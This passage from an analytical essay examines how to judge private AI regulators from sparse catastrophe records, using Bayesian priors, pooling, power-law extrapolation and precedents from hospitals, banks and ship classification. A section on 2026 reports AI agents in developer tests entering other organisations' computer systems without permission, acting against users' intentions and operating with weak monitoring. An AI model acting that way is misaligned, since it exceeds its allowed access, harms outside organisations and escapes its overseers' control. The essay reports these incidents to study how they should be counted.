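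For the five regulators, CBI gives the same two-way choice between rigorous and lax. If the agency has some confidence that a regulator's rate is no higher than 0.01 and wants to show that it is no higher than 0.1, the least favourable prior for a clean record puts all the probability at those two rates. This makes the two-way choice less artificial, because it is the worst case of a much weaker assumption. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1, the agency needs 8 clean years if its initial confidence in the 0.01 bound is 90%, 33 if it is 50% and 57 if it is 10%.

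After a catastrophe the worst case is much harsher. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at the lowest rate the agency considers possible, since a regulator that good would hardly ever have had a catastrophe. If that floor is 0.001, one catastrophe in three years cuts the agency's confidence from 90% to 7%, and if it is 0.0001, to below 1%. Under the simple choice between rigorous and lax, confidence would fall only to 54%. The regulator's licence might therefore depend on the agency's choice of floor, which it would have to defend even though nobody can measure it.

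CBI is conservative about public safety, but not necessarily about closing a good regulator. Zhao and colleagues stress that no single prior is the worst for every question and show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives overoptimistic results.

A short clean record is still useful under CBI. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version by Bishop and colleagues that predicts the chance of safe operation over a limited future period, so that a company can expand in stages. If an agency starts out 90% confident that a regulator's catastrophe rate is 0.01 or less, the worst-case chance of a catastrophe in the first three years is 13%. After three clean years, the worst-case chance for the next three is 5.5%, because a disastrous regulator would probably have had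 a catastrophe already. The agency could therefore let a new regulator take on a small client first and a large one later.

### When the models change

CBI can also make some use of an outdated record. Zhao and colleagues add a second partial claim, that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If the company is certain of this, the old miles count in full. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new version needs another 19 million if the company is 99% confident in the claim, and another 170 million if it is 80% confident. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the same kind of claim for cars that move from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer.

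Suppose the agency is 90% confident that a regulator's rate was at most 0.01 and 90% confident that the regulator oversees new models at least as well as old ones. Ten clean years with the old models then give the agency at least 84% confidence that the regulator's rate with the new ones is at most 0.1. Reaching 95% would take another 14 clean years. Without the doubt about new models, the first ten would have been enough to reach 95%.

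More failure-free evidence can reduce confidence. Past a certain point, extra miles with the old version increase the miles that Zhao and colleagues require of the new one, because the old version looks so safe that the new one could easily be worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a similar effect when an assessor suspects that tests are not independent. A long run without failures then starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. The effect disappears if the software might be completely free of faults, but that is not plausible for a frontier model.

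### The dispute over whose prior decides

Defenders of Bayesian methods argue that the agency needs to know how likely this regulator is to be lax, which a posterior probability gives and a p-value does not. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical treatment of a count of zero and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian statistics. With a posterior, the agency can also weigh its uncertainty about the regulator against the consequences of a mistake.

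Critics can reply that the licence would then depend on the agency's opinion. Suppose a regulator has one catastrophe in three years, and the agency revokes the licence of any regulator that is more likely than not to be lax. If the agency's prior probability of laxness was 10%, the posterior is 46% and the regulator keeps its licence, but if the prior was 15%, the posterior is 57% and the regulator loses it. No evidence in the record could show which prior was right, so the regulator's lawyers would contest the prior rather than the catastrophe. The problem is worse if the agency sets a separate prior for each regulator, because two regulators with identical records could then receive different verdicts.

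The verdict of a classical test can also depend on the agency's choices, such as which test or measure of exposure it uses. An agency that looks at a regulator's staff and methods before granting a licence is also forming a prior, even if it doesn't write down a number.

Bayesians also disagree among themselves. Zhao and colleagues think a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody holds, added for mathematical convenience. They think these assumptions can make the result dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures. Winkler and colleagues think the agency should state its honest beliefs and be cautious only when making its decision.

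The critics have a strong case when a regulator would lose its licence over a short record, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on the prior. Their case is weaker when the agency is deciding how often to inspect, because an inspection costs the regulator little and soon produces better evidence than the prior.

### Checks on the prior

Drug regulators have faced the same worry. In 2022, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier one. In its nonbinding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior in advance. They should list the evidence they used, including any contrary evidence, and explain why they left sources out. If they consult experts,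 they should set the procedure beforehand. They should also report how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors.

A licensing agency could publish something like this table, which gives the probability that a regulator is lax.

| Record | Prior 10% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean years | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 3 clean years | 8% | 16% | 43% |
| One catastrophe in 3 years | 46% | 66% | 88% |
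| Two catastrophes in 3 years | 89% | 95% | 99% |

After two catastrophes, the choice of prior hardly matters, and the agency can defend its verdict to anyone who accepts the two rates. After one, it can still report the prior at which its verdict would change, which is about 12% if it acts when the posterior exceeds 50%. People can then argue over whether 12% is reasonable, which is easier than arguing over a posterior. A fuller report would also vary the two rates, because the likelihood ratio depends on them.

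The draft guidance also recommends measuring a prior's weight as an effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would be equally informative. For a Gamma(a, b) prior, the equivalent is b regulator-years. Over a three-year licence, Gamma(1, 100) supplies 100 of the 103 years behind the final estimate. The FDA warns that a prior this strong can overwhelm the trial whatever the results are. A drug company can respond by enrolling more patients, but an agency cannot enlarge its sample of catastrophes, and weakening the prior brings back the implausibly high estimates of Gamma(0.5, 0).

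Another check is whether the record conflicts with the prior. Under Gamma(1, 100), the chance of at least one catastrophe in three years is only 3%. If one happens, the agency should doubt the prior, but the formula only raises the estimate from 0.010 to 0.019. One remedy in the guidance is a mixture of priors. If the agency gives equal weight to Gamma(1, 100) and Gamma(1, 10), the average rate is 0.055. Three years without a catastrophe lower this to 0.039, while a single catastrophe raises it to 0.135. The increase is large because a single catastrophe is about six times as probable under Gamma(1, 10) as under Gamma(1, 100).

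The agency should settle all of this before the licence begins, when neither side knows what the record will be. An applicant could then dispute the prior, supply evidence against it or decline the licence. If the agency later wants to change the prior, for instance because models have become more dangerous, it should do so on a set date and for all regulators at once. A change made just after one regulator's catastrophe would count the same event twice, in the prior and in the record.

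## Pooling records to gain data

An agency that finds one regulator's record too short can add other records to it. It can combine the records of all five regulators, include countries that run similar schemes, or count harms much smaller than a catastrophe. The added records help only if they resemble what a longer record of that regulator would contain, and a short record seldom has enough events to check that.

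### One record for the whole scheme

Complete pooling treats all the regulators as one. After three years without a catastrophe, the five regulators have 15 regulator-years of data, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/15, or 0.2 catastrophes a year, on their average rate. The limit for each regulator alone is 1 a year, so pooling seems to make the evidence five times stronger.

Pooling lowers the limit only on the average rate. The 15 years of records limit the five regulators' combined rate to about 1 catastrophe a year, an average of 0.2 each. One regulator could still account for that whole total, so the agency knows no more about any single regulator than it did before pooling.

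The pooled limit is also twice the lax rate. If all five regulators were lax, there would be a 22% chance of no catastrophe in three years, compared with 86% if all were rigorous. The five regulators would need six years without a catastrophe to exclude an average rate of 0.1.

A legislature deciding whether to keep the scheme could still use the pooled figure, since it cares about the developers as a group and not about which regulator deserves the credit. An agency deciding on one licence can use it only if all the regulators have the same rate. Counts more uneven than luck would produce, such as three catastrophes all under one regulator, would suggest that the rates differ. But with four rigorous regulators and one lax one, the chance of three or more catastrophes in three years is below 1%, so the agency would almost never see such counts before the licences came up for renewal.

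Pooling across countries appears to provide more data. If ten countries each licensed five regulators, there would be 50 regulator-years every year, and three clean years would limit the average rate to 0.02. But the same ten or so developers would probably sell the same models everywhere, so regulators in ten countries might all be checking one company's safeguards. In that case the agency has counted the same experience ten times, and the limit is still 0.2. The agency should check whether the same model versions appear in several countries' records.

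### Moving each estimate towards the group

Partial pooling is a compromise between judging each regulator alone and treating them all as identical. It uses the gamma-Poisson estimate, (a + x)/(b + T), but the prior now describes how rates vary across the group of regulators. The estimate splits into two parts:

(a + x)/(b + T) = [T/(b + T)] × (x/T) + [b/(b + T)] × (a/b)

x/T is the regulator's own incident rate and a/b is the group average. The weight on the regulator's own rate is T/(b + T), which grows as its record gets longer. Statisticians call the pull towards the group average shrinkage, and people also use it to compare hospitals.

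| Prior for the group | Group average | Weight on own record after 3 years | Estimate after 3 clean years | Estimate after one catastrophe in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 10) | 0.1 | 23% | 0.077 | 0.15 |
| Gamma(0.605, 21.6) | 0.028 | 12% | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Gamma(1, 100) | 0.01 | 3% | 0.0097 | 0.019 |

The middle row fits the running example. Four rates of 0.01 and one of 0.1 have an average of 0.028 and a variance of 0.0013, and b for a gamma distribution is the average divided by the variance. The fit is approximate because the example has only two kinds of regulator, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same estimates, 0.024 and 0.069.

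Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate. After three years, the raw record of a lax regulator is typically wrong by 0.18 catastrophes a year (root mean square error), because it is either 0 or at least 0.33. Shrinkage cuts this error to 0.07. For a rigorous regulator, it cuts the error from 0.06 to 0.02.

Shrinkage makes a bad regulator look better than it is. Three in four lax regulators would have a clean three-year record, and each would receive an estimate of 0.025, a quarter of its true rate. That is a poor result for an agency whose job is to find lax regulators, although no method could do much better with the same data.

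The agency also has to know how much regulators' rates differ, which determines b. In principle, it can estimate this from the records, because regulators with different rates have more uneven counts than the Poisson formula predicts. But five clean records give almost no evidence of whether the rates differ, since the chance of getting them is 66% if every regulator has a rate of 0.028 and 67% if the rates vary as in the middle row of the table. So b has to come from outside the data, which brings back the dispute over whose prior to use.

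Even with an agreed prior, it remains uncertain which of two regulators is safer. Suppose the prior is Gamma(1, 10), and in three years one regulator has no catastrophes and another has one. Their posteriors are Gamma(1, 13) and Gamma(2, 13), and the probability that the regulator with no catastrophes is safer is only 75%.

A coin-tossing argument gives the same figure. A Gamma(1, 13) quantity behaves like the wait for the first event in a random sequence, and a Gamma(2, 13) quantity like the wait for the second event in another sequence with the same average rate. The first wait is longer only if the first two events both come from the other sequence, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. The second wait is therefore longer with a probability of 75%. Neither b nor the length of the record affects this result. If a were 10 instead of 1, meaning that regulators were much more alike,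 the 75% would fall to 59%.

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two regulators only when their exposure differs. A newcomer with one catastrophe in its only year has a raw rate of 1 per year, which is worse than the 0.3 of an established regulator with three in ten years. Under a Gamma(1, 10) prior, the estimates are 0.18 and 0.20, so the newcomer ranks slightly better.

Pooling assumes that the agency has no reason, before it sees the records, to expect one regulator to have a higher rate than another. A regulator that oversees only the most capable models probably doesn't belong in the same group as one that oversees customer-service chatbots, and shrinking its estimated rate towards the group average would make it look safer than it is. A record that is very unlikely under the group's prior is a sign that a regulator doesn't belong. Under the middle row's prior, the chance that at least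 one of the five regulators has two or more catastrophes in three years is about 4%. If that happened, the agency should stop treating that regulator as one of the group.

### Loans that have never defaulted

A bank that calculates its capital from its own risk estimates needs a probability of default for every grade of borrower, including grades in which nobody has defaulted. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche proposed using the order of the grades to get more information from records without defaults. A borrower in a better grade should be no more likely to default than one in a worse grade, so the absence of defaults in a worse grade is also evidence of low risk in the better grades.

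Suppose a bank has 500 loans in its best grade, 300 in the middle and 200 in the worst, and none defaults in a year. For the worst grade, the bank can use only those 200 loans, so the 95% upper limit on the default probability is about 3/200, or 1.5%. For the middle grade, the most pessimistic assumption consistent with the ranking is that its loans are as risky as the worst grade's. The bank can then pool the two grades, and the 500 loans give a limit of about 0.6%. For the best grade, it can pool all 1,000 loans and get about 0.3%, half the limit from that grade's own 500 loans.

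The simple version assumes that defaults are independent. A fuller version adds a common factor, such as the state of the economy; *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) sets out its assumptions in detail. If the common factor gives borrowers' finances a correlation of 12%, the best grade's limit rises from 0.3% to about 1.1%, because a good year for all borrowers could explain the lack of defaults. Similarly, a component shared by several AI developers would make a regulator's clean record weaker evidence.

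The bank must also choose a confidence level. At 50% the best grade's limit would be 0.07%, and at 99% it would be 0.46%. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, suggested using a Bayesian estimate to avoid that choice. With a prior that treats all default probabilities as equally likely, the estimate for 1,000 loans with no defaults is about 0.1%.

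The method would help a licensing agency only if the agency could rank its regulators beforehand. Suppose it ranked all five, and each had three clean years. The regulator ranked best would get a limit of 3/15, or 0.2 a year, and the next four would get 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1. Because the five records were identical, the fivefold difference between the best and worst limits would come entirely from the agency's ranking.

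Banks can defend how they rank borrowers because borrowers publish accounts and decades of defaults have shown that companies with poor ratings fail more often than those with good ones. AI regulators have no such history. An agency might rank them by the size of their staff or the number of tests they run, but a regulator with a small staff and clever software would object, and Hadfield and Clark's proposal is mainly meant to encourage that kind of regulator.

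If a borrower in a good grade defaulted and none in the worse grades did, that would be a sign that the bank had ordered its grades wrongly. The equivalent sign for the agency would be a catastrophe under the regulator it ranked best, so it would discover its mistake late. As with Weinberg's two reactors, the agency might be able to defend its ranking only for two regulators whose procedures differ in a single step.

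### From small harms to large ones

Pooling over severity uses smaller incidents to make up for the lack of recorded catastrophes. An agency counts every incident that caused more than $1 million in damage, fits a curve to the damage amounts, and uses the curve to estimate how often damage should exceed $1 billion.

The usual curve for losses with occasional enormous values is a power law. The share of incidents above a size x is

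(x₀/x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest size counted and α is the exponent. If α is 1, an incident ten times as large is ten times as rare. To estimate α, the agency divides the number of incidents n by the sum of the natural logarithms of x/x₀ over all of them. The standard error is about α/√n.

Suppose 30 incidents above $1 million give an estimate of 1 for α. The standard error is 1/√30, or 0.18, so the 95% range for α runs from about 0.64 to 1.36. To extrapolate from $1 million to $1 billion, the agency has to raise 1,000 to the power of α, which gives a range from about 80 to 12,000.

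| Exponent α | Share of incidents above $1 billion | Average wait for one, with 30 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1 in 84 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 33 years |
| 1.36 | 1 in 11,800 | 395 years |

The share above $1 billion could be 140 times as large at one end of the range as at the other. A regulator with this record could be much worse than the lax regulator in the running example or better than the rigorous one. Narrowing the range to tenfold would take about 140 incidents, and narrowing it to twofold would take about 1,500. Thirty incidents are also too few to tell whether the average loss is finite, since a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, but with an exponent that low, the rare huge losses still dominate the total.

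All these figures assume a power law. The agency will overestimate the risk if the curve bends downwards at large sizes, and underestimate it if a separate cause produces the largest events. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a bend would suggest that the assumption is wrong. But with α near 1, only about three of the 30 incidents would exceed $10 million, too few to reveal a bend between $10 million and $1 billion.

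The bigger worry is that incidents have different causes. Small privacy breaches and stolen biological weapon designs are different kinds of failure, and a regulator might be good at preventing one and useless at preventing the other. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, argue that catastrophes differ so much in their causes and victims that each needs its own mix of policies, and that even oil spills differ significantly among themselves. They also describe the distribution of catastrophes as fat-tailed, with extreme outliers. This is a good reason to use a power law, but it also makes the power law hard to estimate from 30 incidents.

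In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) attempted a similar extrapolation for model behaviour. A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions, so a dangerous answer that never appeared in testing could appear in use. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful behaviour, even when that probability was too small for the behaviour to show up in ordinary sampling. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, describes how the largest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. They fitted this pattern to the test queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

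Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry. Going from $1 million to $1 billion is also a thousandfold increase, but the researchers could measure the probability of a behaviour even when a query turned out harmless, while the agency can only record zero incidents for a harmless year.

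They also acknowledge that the forecasts had no uncertainty estimates and depend on whether the test queries resemble the ones people will send later. A determined attacker's queries may not resemble past traffic. The method forecasts only how often a model gives a harmful answer, so someone would still have to estimate how often such an answer leads to deaths. A regulator could still use the largest probability of a harmful answer seen so far to monitor how close a model is to failing, without waiting for any harm.

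### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during testing. An agency looking for smaller AI incidents to extrapolate from would probably start with these disclosures.

Pooling the records of four AI developers gives nine intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports intrusions at three organisations, which came from six of 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI (2026) reported another in August. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists one by a Meta model and three by Google's Gemini.

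Australia's prime minister announced a tenth case, in which an OpenAI agent entered a health statistics portal in June. In October, OpenAI published four more cases from June and rated two critical, both involving access to an outside organisation's or government's data, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report that relies on Fortune. If the Australian case and these two are all distinct, the total is twelve.

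Other people have counted other things and got very different totals.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies and Australia, July to October | Reported intrusions into other organisations' systems | About 12 |
| OpenAI, mid-October | Cases on its own public list, as Financiarul reports it | 19 |
| METR, June | Documented cases of agents acting against a user's intention | 44 |
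| California, November | Times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing | Over 80 |
| Axios, September | Security incidents under investigation across the industry | Tens of thousands |

METR's figure comes from its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. The last figure is from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. California's figure is an allegation from the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in which the state claims that OpenAI recently admitted to more than 80 cases and refused to give details of them all. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that most cases were low-level and had limited impact, according to 韓's report on the Hong Kong site HK01,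 *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*.

None of the published accounts of the twelve describes a death, a serious injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the number above the FRONTIER Act's threshold is zero. The harm they describe is mostly unauthorised access to data, which the threshold counts only if it leads to injury or property damage.

The twelve are also far from independent. Eight arose in tests by a single contractor, Irregular, which builds environments for testing what AI models can do. Three of the eight were Anthropic's, three were Google's, one was OpenAI's and one was Meta's. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular described all four companies' breaches as part of the same issue and had told the developers about it in late July, though the public heard about the breaches separately over the next seven weeks.

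The contractor and its customers do not quite agree on how many incidents there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. In that scenario, models from a few of its customers attacked the same real website, so the twelve intrusions reached fewer than twelve organisations. Anthropic's report describes three different scenarios, one for each organisation. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), combines the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in one record.

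An agency could therefore defend several totals. The more it merges, the less it can conclude from the absence of catastrophes among the incidents.

| Way of counting | Number of events | 95% upper limit on the share that are catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported intrusion | 12 | 22% |
| Irregular's tests as Anthropic's three scenarios | 7 | 35% |
| Irregular's tests as one event | 5 | 45% |
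| One event for Irregular, one for OpenAI's own testing | 2 | 78% |

The last row makes the strongest claim, but there is some evidence for it. NPR reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If the same lack of monitoring explains the other OpenAI cases, they are one failure that happened in several places.

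Fitting a power law does not help either, because nobody has published a dollar loss for each intrusion. Even if all twelve had known losses above $1 million and the estimated exponent were 1, the 95% range for the share of intrusions with losses above $1 billion would span a factor of about 2,500. With five independent events, the factor would be more than 100,000.

The tests also differ from the conditions a licence would cover. Developers and contractors had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. An agency that pooled these incidents with harms from models on sale would be assuming that the same failures cause both.

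If each company had hired a different regulator before this happened, one contractor's mistake would have put incidents on four regulators' records, and Anthropic's and Google's regulators would each have had three times as many incidents as Meta's. If Irregular itself had been the regulator, as the testing companies in Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming example would be, all eight incidents would have been on one record. The conditional test comparing Irregular with an equally exposed rival that had no incidents gives a p-value of 0.008 if the eight are counted separately, and 1 if they are counted as the single event that Irregular describes.

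OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 events in one evaluation, and that an OpenAI model was responsible for two of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) counts the actions of Anthropic's own model in that evaluation as one incident, separate from the three the company had already disclosed. Whether the evaluation adds one event or 19 to a pooled record depends on a definition that nobody had agreed on beforehand.

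The totals also keep rising, because companies find and disclose cases long after they happen. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the incidents. OpenAI discovered three of its four June cases in August or September, and Google confirmed its three only after a newspaper asked. Irregular has not disclosed its total number of incidents, according to The Record. Anyone deciding on a licence renewal at the end of June would have had none of these events on file.

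Some of this lag makes the less thorough regulator look better. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it went back through 141,006 test runs, and two of the organisations it had entered had noticed nothing. A regulator that made its clients search that thoroughly would record more small incidents than one that did not, so an agency that extrapolated from the counts would conclude that the thorough regulator was more likely to allow a catastrophe.

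## How hospitals, ship inspectors and bank supervisors have been compared

Public bodies in other fields rank the organisations they oversee, and some have done so by counting rare events. Their experience shows what problems small counts cause in practice and which comparisons avoided them.

Justin Dimick, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues tested whether a clean record predicts anything by looking at how later patients fared at hospitals that had recorded no deaths from an operation. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes the study.

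| Operation | Later death rate, hospitals with no recorded deaths | Later death rate, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Removal of a colon cancer | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Removal of part of a lung for cancer | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Removal of a pancreatic cancer | 11.2% | 8.7% |

Having no recorded deaths made no real difference for the first three operations, but for pancreatic cancer the hospitals with no recorded deaths did significantly worse. These hospitals also did fewer operations of every kind in the study, which probably explains both results. A hospital with a death rate of 8.7% has a 63% chance of losing none of five patients, and surgeons who rarely do a difficult operation tend to be worse at it.

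### Surgeons with too few patients

In June 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Kate Walker and colleagues calculated how many operations a surgeon would have to do before those rates could reveal poor performance. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises the results. Walker's team set a modest target of 60% power, which means the rates would miss four in ten poor performers.

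Over three years, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough heart operations or hip fracture repairs to meet the target. Only 17% did enough bowel cancer operations, and 9% did enough gullet or stomach removals. Heart surgeons do around 100 operations a year, while a typical bowel cancer surgeon does about ten. Walker warned that low numbers of operations lead to "false complacency", because patients and hospitals take the absence of bad results as proof of good surgery. Her colleague Jenny Neuburger said that reports on individual surgeons should use outcomes that occur fairly often, unlike death.

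In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) checked the published figures for six kinds of operation in the United Kingdom. Across more than 3,000 entries, the NHS had rated every surgeon but one as acceptable. The researchers calculated that a colon cancer surgeon with the median caseload of 55 operations in three years, and a death rate three times the national 3%, would be detected as an outlier only about 20% of the time.

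The 20% depends on a strict threshold, and a health service could choose a looser one. The control limit that Harrison and colleagues used works out at seven deaths in 55 operations, which an average surgeon would reach about one time in 800. An ordinary binomial test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would flag a surgeon at five deaths and would catch 56% of those with triple the normal death rate. If all 742 colon surgeons were average and had 55 cases each, it would also wrongly flag about 18 of them.

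For the safest operations, no threshold helps identify dangerous surgeons. About 0.08% of patients die after thyroid surgery, and the average surgeon in the figures had done 69 operations. One death would not be statistically significant, so it would take two to flag a surgeon. A surgeon five times as dangerous as average would have two or more deaths only 3% of the time. That surgeon's expected number of deaths is 0.28, almost the same as the 0.3 catastrophes expected from the lax regulator's clients in three years.

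The power calculation gives a rough rule for all these cases. For an 80% chance of detecting that a body has double the normal rate of a rare event, its record must be long enough to expect about ten events at the normal rate. That means about 330 operations for colon cancer, 12,500 for thyroid surgery, and 2,500 for hip replacement, where surgeons had done 48 on average.

Hospitals have more patients than surgeons do, but often still too few. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2006), in *Are mortality rates for different operations related?*, start from the finding that, outside heart surgery, the death rate for a single operation is an unreliable measure of a hospital. *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults* found that a quarter of American hospitals had done fewer than ten cancer operations on Medicare patients in three years. (Medicare is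 the US government's health insurance, mainly for older people.)

*Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, a 2024 benchmarking study of liver and pancreas surgery, shows that a hospital's death rate is harder to judge when it does few operations. The benchmark death rate for removing the head of the pancreas was 2.7%. A hospital that did 20 of these operations a year would count as an outlier only if its death rate over two years reached 14.2%. With 200 operations in total, the threshold would be 6.9%.

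Weak tests also misclassify good hospitals as poor. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data*, an article on the reports published by Queensland, Australia, cites an analysis of similar reports in which fewer than 12% of truly poor hospitals were flagged for high mortality. More than 60% of the hospitals that were flagged were in fact good.

### Mistakes that should never happen

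English hospitals also count "never events", serious incidents that proper precautions should largely prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. As with catastrophes, people tend to treat a single never event as proof of bad management.

Moppett and Moppett (2015), in *Surgical caseload and the risk of surgical Never Events in England*, asked all acute trusts, which run NHS hospitals, for their figures for 2011 to 2014. All 158 replied, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical “Never Events” Occur at Random* (2015). Over three years, the trusts had 742 surgical never events, or about one per 16,400 operations. The number of never events at a trust was not meaningfully associated with other indicators of its safety, and Moppett and Moppett concluded that never events are not a useful measure of the quality of care.

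The average trust had 4.7 never events in the three years. By the Poisson formula, about one in seven equally safe trusts of average size would have two or fewer, and one in ten would have eight or more. So a trust with eight events could easily be as safe as a trust with two, and the conditional test comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.11. The lack of association with other indicators could mean that never events occur at random, or that 4.7 events per trust is too few for a modest difference to show. The study can't show which explanation is right.

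Only about one never event in 15 caused severe harm, or roughly 51 cases across England in three years. That is too few to rank 158 trusts. The average was 0.32 per trust, again close to the lax regulator's expected number of catastrophes.

Olivarius-McAllister, Pandit and colleagues report in *How can never event data be used* that UK regulators used the absolute number of never events to help assess a hospital's safety, without allowing for how many patients it treated. Across 151 trusts from 2017 to 2020, they found that workload explained about half of the variation in the counts (r² = 0.51), so the regulators were partly measuring size.

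A study of California, *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence*, found 142 surgical never events in ten years. After adjusting for volume, it also found no association between these events and any hospital characteristic. The rate was one in 200,000 operations, a twelfth of the English rate. Differences in what each system counts and what hospitals report are a likelier explanation for this gap than Californian surgeons being twelve times as careful. The same would apply to a gap between two AI regulators with different rules for reporting incidents.

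### The dispute over Hospital Compare

Medicare publishes hospital death rates too, on a website called Hospital Compare until December 2020 and on its replacement, Care Compare, since then. The Hospital Compare formula shrinks each hospital's estimate towards the average, as partial pooling does. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, a study of sepsis care in Germany that borrowed the method, explains that this is done because a hospital's rate is unstable when it has few cases, so small hospitals produce more extreme values by chance. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* makes the same point about league tables, where the smallest hospitals tend to fill both the top and the bottom places.

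The formula divides a hospital's predicted mortality by its expected mortality. *Association Between Spending and Survival of Chronic Heart Failure*, which applied it to hospitals for American veterans, bases predicted mortality on the hospital's own results after shrinkage and expected mortality on the characteristics of its patients. A ratio above 1 means that more patients die than their condition would explain.

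Critics object to the average that the formula shrinks towards. Suppose 5% of patients nationally die after an operation, but 10% die at small hospitals, which seldom perform it. If a small hospital's own record gets a tenth of the weight, its estimate will average 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.5%. The published figures would then make hospitals with twice the national death rate look close to average. The critics would instead shrink small hospitals' estimates towards the average for small hospitals.

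Defenders of the formula can answer that using volume this way would mark a hospital down for its size before anyone had looked at how it treats its patients. A good small hospital would have almost no way to show that it was better, since its own record counts for so little. They could add, correctly, that volume doesn't belong in the adjustment for patients. If volume went into both halves of the ratio, a small hospital with a 10% death rate would also have an expected rate of 10%, and so a score of 1. The score would no longer count inexperience against hospitals. Volume belongs only in the top half, where it improves the prediction.

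Some later models of hospital mortality include patient volume. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates*, a 2023 study of intensive care, adds a volume term to a model like Hospital Compare's. Researchers can estimate that term because thousands of hospitals have treated patients for decades. A licensing agency that wanted to shrink a new regulator's estimate toward an average would have to choose between the average for all regulators and the average for new ones, with no data on whether new ones are worse.

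### How port inspectors rank ship inspectors

Ship classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian company DNV, are the closest precedent for private AI regulators. States that register ships authorise these private bodies, known as recognised organisations, to carry out legally required surveys. A shipowner needs their certificates to trade.

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) is an agreement among the maritime authorities of European countries and Canada to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors detain a ship when its faults are too serious for it to sail. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained the ship in 688 of them.

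The Paris MoU also ranks the classification societies. It counts detentions in which inspectors held a society responsible for at least one of the faults, rather than ships that sank. These are a minority of detentions. In 2018, for example, they made up 97 of 566, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. In 2025 such detentions followed 0.43% of inspections.

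The ranking covers three years at a time and includes only societies with at least 60 inspections in that period. For each society it sets two limits on the number of detentions:

Np ± (0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p)))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the allowable detention rate, 2%. z is 1.645, for a one-sided confidence level of 95%. The 0.5 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A society with more detentions than the upper limit ranks as "low" performance, one with fewer than the lower limit ranks as "high", and those between the limits rank as "medium".

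The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections and 11 detentions from 2023 to 2025. At the 2% yardstick, its expected number is 273 × 0.02 = 5.46, with a standard deviation of √(5.46 × 0.98) = 2.31. The upper limit is

5.46 + 0.5 + 1.645 × 2.31 = 9.8

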